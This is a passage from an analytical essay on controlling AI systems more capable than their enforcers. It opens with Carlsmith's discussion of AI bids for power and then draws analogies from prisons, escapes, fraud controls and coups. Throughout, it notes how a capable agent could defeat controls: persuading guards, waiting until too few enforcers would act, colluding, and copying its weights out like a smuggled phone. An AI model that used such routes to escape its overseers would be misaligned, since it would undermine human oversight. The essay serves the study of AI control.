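However, one AI's bid for power could change the incentives of the others. Carlsmith notes that the bid might weaken society enough for other AIs' bids to succeed, or that other AIs might join it in the hope of sharing the spoils. A group that seemed strong enough to enforce the rules could then lose some of its strongest members just when it needed them.

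Systems that are less likely to rebel can provide some help. Carlsmith suggests that AIs without long-term goals could check code for hidden flaws or judge whether a proposed action looks suspicious. People could also use tools whose properties they can verify. In some settings, such as encryption with good ciphers, the defender has a natural advantage, so less capable enforcers can restrict a more capable agent.

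The point at which control breaks down therefore depends on how strong the AI is relative to its enforcers, not on a fixed level of intelligence. A group of governments with reliable AIs of their own might be able to control an AI that one company could not. The same AI might lose any physical contest with them but still get its way by persuasion, so enforcers have to compare strengths for each route it could take. Hobbes adds that a group is large enough when the enemy's advantage is not obvious enough to "move him to attempt". That test depends on how strong the enforcers look to the agent. A very capable agent may be better than the enforcers at judging how many of them would act, and it can wait until too few would.

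## Prisons: how people who can reach their guards are held

On an ordinary prison wing, a handful of officers work among dozens of prisoners who do not want to be there. If enough prisoners acted together, they could overpower the officers at almost any time. They seldom try, and very few ever escape. Among human institutions, prisons are the hardest test of the sceptics' claim, because prisoners never agreed to the rules.

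### What guards can give and take away

In *The Society of Captives* (1958), the sociologist Gresham Sykes studied a maximum security prison in New Jersey, using its records, interviews with guards and inmates, and his observation of daily life. He wrote at the height of the Cold War and chose a prison because it was the closest thing to a totalitarian system in American life. *Sykes's problem of order in and out of context* (2022) argues that his famous passages on the pains of imprisonment have drawn attention away from his analysis of the prison as a "system of power".

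In a chapter called "The Defects of Total Power", Sykes explains why the guards, whose power was total on paper, had much less in practice. People usually obey officials partly out of a sense of duty, and most inmates felt none. Force could stop a fight, but it was a clumsy way to get more than a thousand men through a mess hall. Punishment made little difference to men who had already lost their liberty, and the prison had taken away most of what it might have offered as rewards. In the deterrence condition, this means the guards could not make *L* very large or compliance much more attractive. One of the few valuable things a guard could do for an inmate was to overlook an offence.

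In Sykes's account, guards lost authority through friendship, reciprocity and default. A guard spent his shift among inmates and saw much less of the officials who wrote the rules, so he easily came to sympathise with the men he guarded. He also depended on them, because his superiors judged him by how smoothly his cell block ran, so he let small offences pass in return for a quiet shift. He had to consider, too, that in a riot they might take him hostage and remember how he had treated them. He could also lose authority by default, if he let an inmate take over minor chores and eventually decisions that belonged to the guard.

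None of this requires a bribe or a threat, so an honest guard is vulnerable to it too. An inmate much better than the guard at reading people would find each of these routes easier.

### Keeping order by negotiation

Researchers disagree about whether such bargains are a failure of control or the way control works. In *The Caretakers of Punishment*, Scott reviews research on prison officers, including work by Alison Liebling and David Price. They see officers as peacekeepers who keep order mainly by talking to prisoners and using less power than they have. Officers need prisoners' goodwill to get through the day, partly because prisoners serve the meals and help run the library. The rules are also so extensive that applying them all would be highly oppressive. Scott is more critical, arguing that prisons run largely without law because officers choose which rules to apply and to whom.

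English prisons once tried to stop prisoners from influencing guards through friendship. Under the separate system, warders could say little to prisoners and could not form personal relationships with them. The authorities allowed talking in 1922. Officers now often justify good relations with prisoners as "dynamic security", the idea that staff who know their prisoners hear about trouble early. Preventing these friendships makes guards harder to corrupt, but it also means they know less about what is going on.

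Crewe, Liebling and Hulley (2014), in *Heavy–light, absent–present*, draw on surveys of 1,145 prisoners and 500 staff in seven public and private prisons to argue that officers' under-use of power is dangerous too. They revisit an earlier comparison of two English high-security prisons. Albany supervised its prisoners closely and had more clashes between prisoners and staff. Long Lartin gave prisoners more freedom and relied on good relations, but it had more serious trouble among prisoners and, later, two murders. In Long Lartin and similar prisons, staff had stopped enforcing legitimate rules and let parts of the landings become no-go areas. Crewe and colleagues also cite Liebling's observation that escapes from Doncaster, a privately run prison, could have come from excessive trust between staff and prisoners.

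The political scientist John DiIulio thought the remedy was strictness. He compared prisons in Texas, Michigan and California and credited Texas's security-conscious, paramilitary bureaucracy with the calmest daily life of the three. Crewe and colleagues agree that management makes a large difference, but they doubt that rigid enforcement is the only answer to disorder. They expect coercive regimes to achieve order but get less cooperation and worse compliance in the long run.

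The economist David Skarbek argues in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014) that California's prison gangs arose because prisoners needed someone to protect them and enforce their deals. When prisons were smaller, an informal convict code was enough, since people knew who kept his word. As numbers grew, prisoners could no longer rely on reputations and turned to gangs. A gang answers for its members' debts and misconduct, so it has a reason to discipline them. In *The Puzzle of Prison Order* (2020), Skarbek compares prisons in several countries and finds that prisoners govern themselves more where officials do less to govern them.

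Gangs of this kind practise mutual enforcement inside an institution that was supposed to do the enforcing. Such a prison fits Chin and colleagues' point that someone can have control at one level and lose it at another, since the state still decides who can leave even where gangs may decide who can trade. The arrangement suits officials only while a quiet wing is good for the gangs' business. If the gangs ever wanted something they could get through disorder, they would already be organised enough to cause it.

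### Who gets out

When staff lose control of a landing, the prisoners usually remain in the prison. HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded 14 escapes in the year to March 2026, out of a prison population of about 87,000. All 14 prisoners escaped while being escorted outside prison, 11 by contractors and three by prison staff. Escapes from inside prisons have not exceeded four in any year since the one ending in March 2005.

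The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) defines an escape fairly narrowly. A prisoner has to breach the secure perimeter of a closed prison or get beyond the control of an escort. The incident is counted only if the prisoner stays free for at least 15 minutes or commits an offence before recapture. Someone who walks out of an open prison, where there is no barrier to overcome, has *absconded*. Someone on temporary release counts as having failed to return if they are not back by midnight on the due date.

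| Way of leaving, year to March 2026 | Prisoners | Still at large after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a closed prison | 0 | 0 |
| Escape from an escort | 14 | 4 |
| Abscond from open conditions | 78 | 30 |
| Failure to return from temporary release | 51 | 12 |

Escapes under escort and failures to return from temporary release were both rare. Contractors made 589,420 escort journeys, about 54,000 for each escape. Prisons granted temporary release 404,005 times, and about one release in 7,900 ended in a failure to return.

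Prisons also released 192 people by mistake, nearly 14 times as many as escaped. Staff had miscalculated a sentence, for example, or mislaid a warrant. The figure of 192 will probably rise as more cases come to light, as the previous year's did, from 258 to 312. Officials count a mistaken release as an escape if they believe the prisoner caused the mistake, so a prisoner who caused one without leaving a trace would be counted as a staff error. Few prisoners are likely to manage that, but the figures would be a poor guide to how well prisons would hold an agent that could.

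Open prisons give some idea of what happens without a wall. Absconds fell from 1,301 in the year to March 2004 to 78 in the latest year, though that was up by more than a third on the year before. Open prisons lost 112 prisoners for every 1,000 serving time for theft, against 41 for every 1,000 serving time for robbery. Officials try to pick people for open prisons who will stay, so they would presumably lose far more prisoners if they took down the walls everywhere.

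Category A prisoners are at the other extreme. Their escape would be highly dangerous to the public, the police or the state, and the Ministry of Justice says that for them "the aim must be to make escape impossible". Two have escaped in 29 years. British officials therefore hold themselves to something like the defenders' standard for these prisoners, but accept a modest failure rate for those on temporary release.

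### Keeping some enforcers at a distance

To get closer to that standard, prisons use *partial one-way constraints*, which make some enforcers harder, but not impossible, to reach. In American prisons, officers who work among inmates generally carry no guns, because an inmate who overpowered one would then be armed. The armed officers stand in towers or patrol outside the fence, where inmates have little chance to befriend them.

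If only an officer in a separate control room can open a prison's outer doors, an inmate who overpowers the officer on the landing still cannot leave. Firms divide duties among employees for much the same reason. Many American prison systems also tell staff to ignore orders from any colleague whom inmates have taken hostage, whatever that colleague's rank, so inmates who capture the warden cannot use the warden's orders to get the gate opened.

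HMPPS recorded 41 hostage incidents in the year to March 2026. In 31 of them, the only hostages were other prisoners, so at most ten involved staff. Nobody escaped from inside a prison that year, so none of the 41 incidents got a prisoner out.

These constraints are only partial because each one depends on a person. The officer in the tower has a family and perhaps debts, and an inmate could have friends outside approach him. But the inmate has to win over someone he rarely meets, and often the guard he sees every day as well. That is a serious obstacle for a man with a few supervised ways to communicate, but it would be a smaller one for an agent that could talk to many people at once.

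Prison perimeters stop people much better than they stop contraband. Staff in England and Wales found illicit items on 76,740 occasions in the year to March 2026, nearly nine finds for every ten prisoners. They found drugs 26,630 times and weapons 13,284 times. These counts rise when staff search harder as well as when prisoners have more contraband. Random drug tests would be a better measure, but too few prisons now carry out enough of them to give a reliable estimate. In 2017–18, the last year with one, 21% of tests were positive. HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales Annual Report 2025–26* describes bored prisoners turning to "readily available drugs" in a passage on the long-term, high-security prisons.

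Prisoners make some of their weapons and alcohol, but mobile phones have to come from outside, and staff found 15,375 of them in a year when no prisoner got out through the perimeter. A hidden phone also makes its owner less isolated, because they can talk to anyone outside with nobody listening. An AI whose weights could leave as a file might be harder to contain than a prisoner, for the same reason that a phone is harder to keep out than a prisoner is to keep in.

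### Ten escapes in New Orleans

Early on 16 May 2025, ten inmates broke out of the Orleans Justice Center, the New Orleans jail, and climbed its fence. One was a convicted murderer. They left a message on the wall that read "To Easy LoL". Staff discovered the escape more than seven hours later, during a routine morning headcount.

The jail had the equipment to keep guards at a distance from inmates, but often lacked people to operate it. Paterson reports in *New Orleans sheriff wants to end federal jail oversight* that, according to court-appointed monitors, the staff member assigned to watch the unit from a control post went to lunch and nobody took over. The jail also had about 900 cameras, which the head of a local watchdog group told Newsday (2025) were "cold comfort if no one is watching them". The jail held around 1,300 inmates at a time when the sheriff thought her staff could properly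 supervise about 900, according to the trade news site Corrections1.

The building was in poor condition too. *Around 160 locks need replacing at Orleans jail, AG estimates* (Joseph, 2025) reports the state attorney general's estimate of how many doors needed repairs or new mechanisms. The sheriff had complained about the locks since 2022, and her officials asked the city for a new system only days before the escape. Replacing the locks would have cost $5.2 million, according to *Unclear what's changed since New Orleans' historic jailbreak* (Axios, 2025). Six months after the escape, the attorney general knew of only one of the jail's 24 housing pods with new locks and hinges, though the monitors later reported significant progress. A limit can last under repeated attempts if guards learn from each failure, but these guards were slow to fix a weakness they already knew about.

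Staff had also neglected their rounds. A state audit found that they carried out 2,700 of the 9,072 security checks required in the week of the escape, according to a summary by the television station WBRZ, *State audit claims New Orleans Parish Sheriff's Office's failures contributed to 2025 jailbreak*. Staff had been logging checks they had not made for some time. *Compliance Report #21* (Frasier, Vassallo and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal audit that compared the logs with what staff did during one week in April 2024. The day shift had performed 15% of the checks it recorded, and the night shift 7%.

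Frasier and colleagues are the court's monitors for the New Orleans jail. A federal judge had overseen the jail since 2013, and the monitors reported to the court every six months. They could describe the failures in detail but could not make deputies walk the corridors or make the city pay for locks. The jail fully complied with 67% of the court's requirements in 2020 but only 40% in the latest report. Hurwicz's circle of guardians depends on the assumption that being watched makes each guard honest, which for years did not hold in New Orleans.

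One employee went to prison. ABC News' *New Orleans jail worker gets 2.5 years in prison* (2026) reports that he had shut off the water in a cell without the required work order, which cleared the way for the escape. He pleaded guilty to malfeasance, and his lawyer said his client knew nothing of the plan. If that is true, the inmates got an enforcer's help without having to persuade him. A grand jury also indicted the sheriff, who had already lost her bid for re-election, on 30 counts including malfeasance and falsifying records. She has pleaded not guilty.

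Police caught three of the men by the first evening, according to Prison Legal News. A week later, five were still free and about 200 officers were looking for them. The last was free for five months before police found him under a house in Atlanta. Besides the jail worker, officers arrested at least 14 people on suspicion of giving the escapees help such as food, cash, transport and shelter. During the search, enforcers who had been out of reach no longer felt safe. The district attorney said that two lawyers who had helped convict one of the men left town with their families for fear of retaliation (Michigan Public, 2025).

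### Walls, penalties and pursuit

Prisoners may stay because they cannot get out, because they fear the penalty for trying, or because they expect the police to bring them back. How much each reason matters varies from one prisoner to another.

Open prisons do not rely on walls to hold people. Suppose a prisoner in one can leave whenever he likes, without difficulty. Of the 78 people who absconded from open conditions, 30 were still free after 30 days. If he takes 30 in 78 as his chance of lasting freedom, which is a generous estimate, he meets the deterrence condition and stays as long as recapture would harm him by more than five-eighths of what that freedom is worth to him. A prisoner with 20 years left to serve might not meet that condition, but one with three months left probably would easily, since he gains little by leaving early and risks a longer sentence in a closed prison. The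 estimate is also based only on people who chose to leave, and prisoners with a worse chance of avoiding recapture may have been more likely to stay.

Penalties do much less to explain why a man who expects to die in prison stays there. He has a great deal to gain from escaping, and as Sykes saw, officials can take little more from him. Yet Category A prisoners, some of whom are in that position, almost never escape. Walls, distant enforcers and the close supervision that officials reserve for such prisoners must be the main reasons. This supports the defenders of the one-way constraint, because prison services rely most on separation when an escape would be most dangerous. It does not show that the separation has to be complete. Even the most secure prisons depend on staff whom prisoners can talk to, and New Orleans shows that a wall does little to hold prisoners when those staff neglect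 it.

Pursuit helps in both cases. Of the 143 people in England and Wales who escaped, absconded or failed to return, 97 were no longer at large after 30 days. In New Orleans the locks, the guards and the threat of punishment all failed on the same night, but the police still recovered all ten men. Sceptics can fairly count that as control without a one-way constraint, because the fugitives could hide from the police, threaten witnesses or call on friends.

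Hart's condition for sanctions was easily met, because the city and the country outside the jail were vastly stronger than ten men on the run. The escape also didn't weaken the police, so they could spend five months on the search. The fugitives needed places to sleep and people to feed them, so investigators could question their relatives and friends. If an escapee needed no one's help to stay free, investigators would have far fewer people to question.

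## Law, firms and armies: how people who could defeat the rules are kept to them

Prisons keep some of their enforcers where inmates can hardly reach them. Most other institutions have to control people with more freedom, and often more power, than inmates. Citizens far outnumber the police, accountants hold the passwords to their employer's bank account, and generals command enough troops to arrest the government.

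### Fear of getting caught

In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, though fraud changed less. In *Deterrence*, a review of research on how the threat of punishment affects crime, Nagin finds cases like this the most convincing evidence that police prevent crime. Because the crime rate had not caused the arrests, it is easier to attribute the rise in crime to the loss of police.

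Lawmakers can try to deter crime by making punishment more certain or more severe. The eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria thought certainty mattered more. Nagin agrees, but adds that nearly all the good evidence about certainty concerns arrest, not the prosecution, conviction and sentencing that come after it. That evidence is of little use in judging whether mandatory prison terms for people the police catch would deter anyone. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment.

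Most of the evidence suggests that harsher punishment does little to deter crime. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took felons who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer, but this had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offenders face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, but researchers found no clear drop in crime at that age. Young men in a national survey thought their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by about five percentage points when they legally became adults, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

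California's "three strikes" law had more effect. People with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third, had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people with only one. In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, led many people to pay overdue fines. Nagin concludes that short punishments can deter crime, but that making a long sentence longer deters little more.

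The deterrence condition explains part of the advantage of certainty, because a thief who fails goes without the money as well as paying the penalty. The employee with a 70% chance of stealing $100,000 could expect to gain $5,000. If the company doubles her loss from failing to $400,000, she can expect to lose $55,000. If it instead doubles her chance of failing to 60%, she can expect to lose $85,000.

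Arrest also has consequences that have little to do with the sentence. Friends and relatives may disapprove, and an employer may fire the person before the trial. These consequences can be worse than the official penalty, so a person with a good job may fear an arrest that would lead to only a small fine.

Police also prevent crimes without arresting anyone. Nagin distinguishes officers who catch offenders after a crime from officers acting as "sentinels", whose presence deters people from committing one. He thinks the sentinels account for most of the deterrence. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols at the places with the most crime reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Reviews of similar experiments found no sign that the crime moved to nearby areas.

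These findings support the sceptics' view that enforcers can control people who can reach them. They give less reason for confidence when the capability gap is large, because a more capable offender is harder to catch, and harsher penalties are a poor substitute for a high chance of being caught, even with ordinary offenders.

### Obeying when nobody is looking

American police typically solve fewer than half of the violent crimes reported to them and fewer than a fifth of the property crimes. Most people could probably get away with an occasional theft, but they don't spend their lives looking for opportunities.

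For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke six laws, including those against speeding, littering, drunk driving and shoplifting. People who saw the authorities as legitimate, and so felt they ought to obey them, reported breaking fewer laws. Legitimacy predicted compliance better than the perceived risk of getting caught did, and people's own moral views predicted it better still. Tyler also found that legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the police and courts had treated them fairly, even when they lost.

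The study relies on self-reports, and most of the offences were minor. It is also hard to tell whether people's attitudes affect their behaviour or the reverse, since someone who often breaks the law may come to think less of the police. A cleaner test would compare people with different attitudes in a place with no sanctions, then introduce sanctions and see what changed. Something close to this happened by accident in New York.

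### Diplomats who could park anywhere

Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats at the United Nations accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid parking tickets in New York, with fines of over $18 million. Police could ticket their cars, but diplomatic immunity meant nobody could make them pay. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) used the city's records to compare diplomats from 149 countries. All had the same immunity, and 87% of the missions were within a mile of the UN complex, so neither the law nor the local supply of parking spaces could explain large differences between countries.

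The differences were enormous, as these average numbers of unpaid tickets per diplomat per year show.

| Country | Before enforcement | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries that score badly on an international corruption index left far more parking tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimated that moving from Nigeria's score to Norway's was associated with a drop of about 80%. Differences in national income did not explain the pattern, and neither did the demands of the job, because it also held for tickets issued late at night and well away from the UN. Albergaria and Fávero (2017), in *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’*, confirmed the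 main findings but cautioned that countries with no unpaid tickets may need a separate explanation. Turkey, for instance, had none because its diplomats paid their fines.

Norwegian diplomats in New York could have blocked a fire hydrant every day without penalty, but they chose not to. A simple economic theory of crime would have predicted that everyone with immunity would park illegally. Carlsmith would call the Norwegians' restraint inhibition, and here it worked without any sanction from New York.

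In October 2002, the State Department allowed New York City to take away the diplomatic number plates of cars with three or more unpaid parking tickets. The city made an example of 30 countries, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The diplomats' scruples are very unlikely to have changed in a few weeks, so the sanction must explain most of the fall. Violations had also fallen after the attacks of September 2001, but much less sharply. Congress had also let the city ask for unpaid fines, plus a 10% surcharge, to be deducted from a country's foreign aid, but nobody ever used this power.

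Fisman and Miguel conclude that both norms and enforcement matter, and that enforcement had the larger effect in this case. Norms still mattered under enforcement, since diplomats from more corrupt countries still had more unpaid tickets, though everyone now had very few.

Norms also weakened when nobody enforced the rules. Diplomats got tickets more often the longer they stayed in New York, perhaps because they learned that they would not be punished. The proportional increase was fastest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few tickets. Good behaviour on arrival was thus an imperfect guide to later behaviour.

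Fear of punishment at home could partly explain what looks like a norm. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, most about the general problem. They also found no sign that governments recalled early offenders sooner. They accept that this evidence doesn't rule out fear of punishment, since a diplomat who feared it might have parked legally to avoid it.

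The case also shows that an agent can be immune to one sanction and vulnerable to another. The city couldn't take the diplomats to court, but they wanted to keep driving, and their plates came from an authority they did not control. A diplomat who could have issued himself valid plates would have had little to fear. The diplomats also stood to gain only a convenient parking space, and few people would take a serious risk for that.

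### Dividing the work

A company cannot keep its accountants away from its money, but it can divide their work so that none of them can steal alone. One employee adds new suppliers to the payment system, another approves their invoices, a third releases the payments, and a fourth compares the bank statement with the company's books. An employee who invents a supplier then needs somebody else to approve the false invoice. Under this arrangement, called *separation of duties*, colleagues guard one another, rather as in Hurwicz's circle.

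The strength of separation of duties depends on how hard it is to recruit accomplices. Suppose a theft requires two colleagues to agree, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing and an 80% chance of reporting the plan. The thief has a 4% chance of recruiting both. A more persuasive thief with an 80% chance of recruiting each colleague has a 64% chance of recruiting both, 16 times as high, even though the company's procedures and staff are the same. Separation of duties is therefore a good control over employees with ordinary powers of persuasion, but it fails the defenders' test for a limit that is close enough to one-way.

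Rotation catches frauds that need constant attention. In a scheme called *lapping*, a clerk steals one customer's payment, covers the gap with the next customer's payment, and then has to keep covering each new gap the same way. If the company makes the clerk take two weeks' holiday, a replacement may notice that the accounts don't match. Rotation also gives employees less time to become friendly enough to conspire.

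International auditing standards require auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no serious misstatement, whether from fraud or error. This is a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors test samples instead of checking every transaction, and they have to finish in a reasonable time at a reasonable cost. Many figures, such as the value of an unsold building, depend on judgement. Auditors are also rarely experts in forgery, so they may not detect a convincing false document.

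Auditing standards identify two particular difficulties. In *collusion*, several people support one another's lies, so an auditor who asks a second person for confirmation gets the same false answer. In *management override*, a senior person uses authority to bypass controls that work on everyone else. For example, a finance director can order a clerk to record a false sale. The standards treat override as a risk in every organisation, however honest its managers seem, and require auditors to test accounting entries and look for bias in managers' estimates.

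A rough calculation shows why override is so dangerous. Auditors often think of their risk as the product of three probabilities: that a serious misstatement arises, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditors miss it too. If these are 20%, 10% and 10%, false accounts get through 0.2% of the time. Suppose the finance director is responsible for any misstatement. She can switch off the controls, so that they miss it every time, and forge documents, so that the auditors miss it half the time. The risk rises fiftyfold, to 10%, because one person with enough authority has weakened two safeguards that were supposed to be separate.

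### What fraud examiners find

The best-known figures on employee fraud come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate it. In its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), members estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. The association multiplies this by the size of the world economy to get a global loss of more than $5.5 trillion. Both figures rest on the members' opinion, since nobody can count undetected frauds.

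The remaining figures come from a survey of 2,402 actual cases in 143 countries. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, provided the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who did it. The sample therefore overrepresents large frauds and omits undetected ones. We can learn a good deal from it about how frauds are discovered, but not what share of attempts succeed.

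The median loss was $104,000, and the typical fraud went undetected for 12 months. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15%, while external auditors found no more than 3%, although they audited 83% of the organisations. A fraudster's coworkers are evidently more useful as enforcers than external auditors are.

Organisations that rotated jobs or required holidays had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those that did neither. The difference was similar for surprise audits, which were also associated with detection after eight months instead of 16. These comparisons don't prove that the controls caused the differences, because organisations that carry out surprise audits are probably careful in other ways too. Only 27% of the organisations rotated jobs or required holidays.

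ACFE's figures also suggest what happens when offenders have more power over the controls.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median time to detection | Dismissed | No internal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | 75% | 2% |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | 68% | 2% |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | 52% | 12% |

Executives have access to larger sums, which explains some of the difference in losses. Their access doesn't so easily explain why their frauds last nearly three times as long as those of ordinary employees, or why they more often escape punishment. Executives are best able to override controls and influence whoever decides what happens to them. Examiners named override as the main weakness in 19% of all cases, second only to a lack of controls, at 33%.

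Collusion has a similar effect. The median loss was $55,000 for frauds by one person and $324,000 for those involving three or more. Both kinds typically lasted 12 months, so by this measure the larger groups were no harder to catch, but they took money much faster. Almost half of the cases involved at least two people. Separation of duties may deter many employees from looking for an accomplice, but many who commit large frauds find one.

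Firms are fairly good at punishing fraudsters once they identify them, and much worse at getting the money back. Victims reported 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. Yet 56% of the organisations recovered nothing, and only 15% recovered everything. Four in five changed their controls afterwards.

### The trader who checked his own trades

One employee, Nick Leeson, destroyed Barings, a London bank founded in 1762. He ran its futures trading in Singapore from 1992, and he also ran the office that recorded and settled the trades. He could therefore decide how his own bad bets appeared in the books, and he hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888.

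According to the official inquiry, the hidden losses were about £2 million at the end of 1992, £23 million a year later and £208 million at the end of 1994. After visiting in the summer of 1994, the bank's internal auditors warned that Leeson controlled both trading and settlement and could therefore override the controls. They recommended separating the two jobs, but managers did not do so in time. When external auditors later asked about a large gap in the accounts, Leeson gave them forged documents.

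By then the threat of punishment did little to deter Leeson, because exposure would already have cost him his career and probably his freedom. Another large bet added little to what he stood to lose and offered a chance of winning the money back. He bet heavily on the Japanese stock market, which fell after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995. By the end of February the losses had reached £827 million, more than the bank could cover.

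Leeson relied on his position rather than exceptional skill at deception, and several people had noticed that something was wrong. Separation of duties, a standard control, would have exposed him, but Barings had failed to apply it to an employee who seemed to be making a great deal of money.

The police caught Leeson, and a court in Singapore sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. The Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1. The failure was tolerable for the financial system, because other institutions survived to clean up after it, but irreparable for the bank's owners.

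### An army that could overthrow its government

A chief executive who overrides every control in the company is still weaker than the police, but in most countries nobody is stronger than the army. A force strong enough to protect a government from its enemies is usually strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. On the traditional view, a ruler who builds a strong army in response to a foreign threat runs a greater risk of a coup.

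McMahon and Slantchev (2015) use a formal model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* to argue that this reasoning is flawed. Officers who seize power also inherit the country's enemies, so they have to consider both whether they can overthrow the government and whether they can then defeat the opponent it was facing. As that opponent gets stronger, power becomes less attractive, and the army has more reason to stay loyal.

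A foreign threat can deter a general from attempting a coup that would probably succeed. Suppose he would gain 100 by ruling the country instead of serving it, and would lose 100 if a coup failed. With a 60% chance of success, a coup is worth 60 − 40, or 20, so he attempts it. Now suppose a hostile neighbour has a 50% chance of conquering the country and removing whoever is in charge. The expected gain from ruling falls to 50, while the punishment for a failed coup stays the same. The coup is then worth 30 − 40, or −10, so the general stays loyal.

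In the full model, problems arise when the ruler and the army disagree about how serious the threat is. A ruler who thinks the country is in danger may expect loyalty from officers who privately know that it is safe. Officers also have a reason to exaggerate the danger if doing so brings them more money and fewer restrictions. Rulers know this, so they may disbelieve an accurate warning. Some set up separate intelligence services to check what the army tells them.

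In a correction to the article, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies which found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. This fits the model, though wars may discourage coups for other reasons, such as patriotism or many troops being far from the capital.

Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler by refusing to defend the ruler against an uprising, as well as by staging a coup. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it may have little reason to fight for the old one. In 2011 the Egyptian army did not crush the protests against President Hosni Mubarak, and he fell after 18 days. Threats that deter an army from attacking its government don't necessarily make it defend that government.

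Rulers have two common ways to make their armies safer. One is to share power. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine argue that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because the leader and the commanders have fought together for years and trust one another's promises. This is a kind of mutual enforcement, but it depends on a history that few rulers can create on purpose.

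The other is to build rival forces, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force outside the army's command. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, an article on the work of the political scientist Erica De Bruin, reports that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, but that it may have downsides. In Sudan, for example, President Omar al-Bashir built up the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, partly as a counterweight to the army. The two forces joined in removing him in 2019, and in 2023 they began a civil war against each other. The four ordinary farmers faced the same danger when a second strong farmer moved into their valley.

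### Coups as contests over expectations

A few hundred soldiers can sometimes take over a country with an army of many thousands. In *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on long interviews with participants in coups in Ghana, Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers care less about who governs than about avoiding a civil war within the army and not ending up on the losing side. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the others will do and supports whichever side seems likely to win.

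Plotters can exploit this by acting as though they have already won. They seize the broadcasting station, announce that the government has fallen, and try to stop anyone from contradicting them. If enough officers believe this, the government does fall. Senior generals have the best chance because they can summon other commanders and issue orders through normal channels. Junior soldiers can do neither, and their coups fail more often.

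A coup can also fail because people lose confidence in it. In August 1991, the plotters against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they nominally commanded overwhelming force. But they looked nervous at a televised press conference, and the state news broadcast showed Boris Yeltsin defying them while standing on a tank. Commanders began to doubt that the coup would succeed, and it collapsed within three days.

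Singh's account applies Hume's point about opinion to the moment when a government is most vulnerable. It also makes skill at persuasion look even more important than it does in a firm, because a plotter who controls what officers believe about one another may not need to win over any of them individually, while a fraudster has to win over particular colleagues.

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted coup attempts, which they define as open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove a country's leader. They call an attempt successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. From 1950 to 2010 they found 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. By late 2023 their count had reached about 490, and the success rate was still about half. In the last three months of 2025, soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and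 tried but failed to do so in Benin.

About half of coup attempts succeed, which would be an unacceptable failure rate for a prison. But there were only about seven or eight attempts a year worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and many countries had none. Armies obey mainly because officers don't try to take power, not because somebody would stop them. The success rate also comes from plotters who thought they had a reasonable chance, and it leaves out conspiracies that fell apart in private, so an average army that decided to attempt a coup might do better or worse.

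### How the failures compare

No single failure rate covers all three institutions, but they clearly rely on different things.

| | Law | Firms | Armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly prevents a breach | Norms and the risk of getting caught | Divided duties and colleagues who report fraud | Loyalty, shared enemies and doubt about who would join a coup |
| How often control fails | Often, mostly in small ways | Unknown overall; the frauds in the survey typically last a year | Rarely, but about half of open attempts succeed |
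| Who repairs the damage | Police and courts | The firm and the courts, though most victims recover nothing | Loyal troops if the coup fails; sometimes foreign governments if it succeeds |

The law can tolerate frequent failures because one offender seldom weakens the police. A thief who escapes today faces the same police force tomorrow, and New York City could tolerate years of parking violations before it found a sanction that worked. Firms have less room for error, but they are backed by a larger institution, the legal system. Leeson still had to face the courts after Barings collapsed.

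Of the three, armies come closest to having a large capability gap over the people who control them, at least in force. In many countries, civilians have governed powerful armies for generations without a stronger force at home to restrain them, which is evidence that control does not always need a one-way constraint. But a general plotting a coup still needs other officers to follow him, and any of them could refuse, hesitate or warn the government. He can use the army's strength only if thousands of soldiers act together. If he could operate all the tanks himself, the doubts that stop most coups would disappear.

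The consequences of failure are also different. The government can put the plotters on trial if a coup fails, but if it succeeds, the plotters appoint the judges, and anyone who wants to punish them usually has to wait for another coup, a popular uprising or help from abroad.

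## Conquests, companies and clever subordinates: control across large gaps among humans

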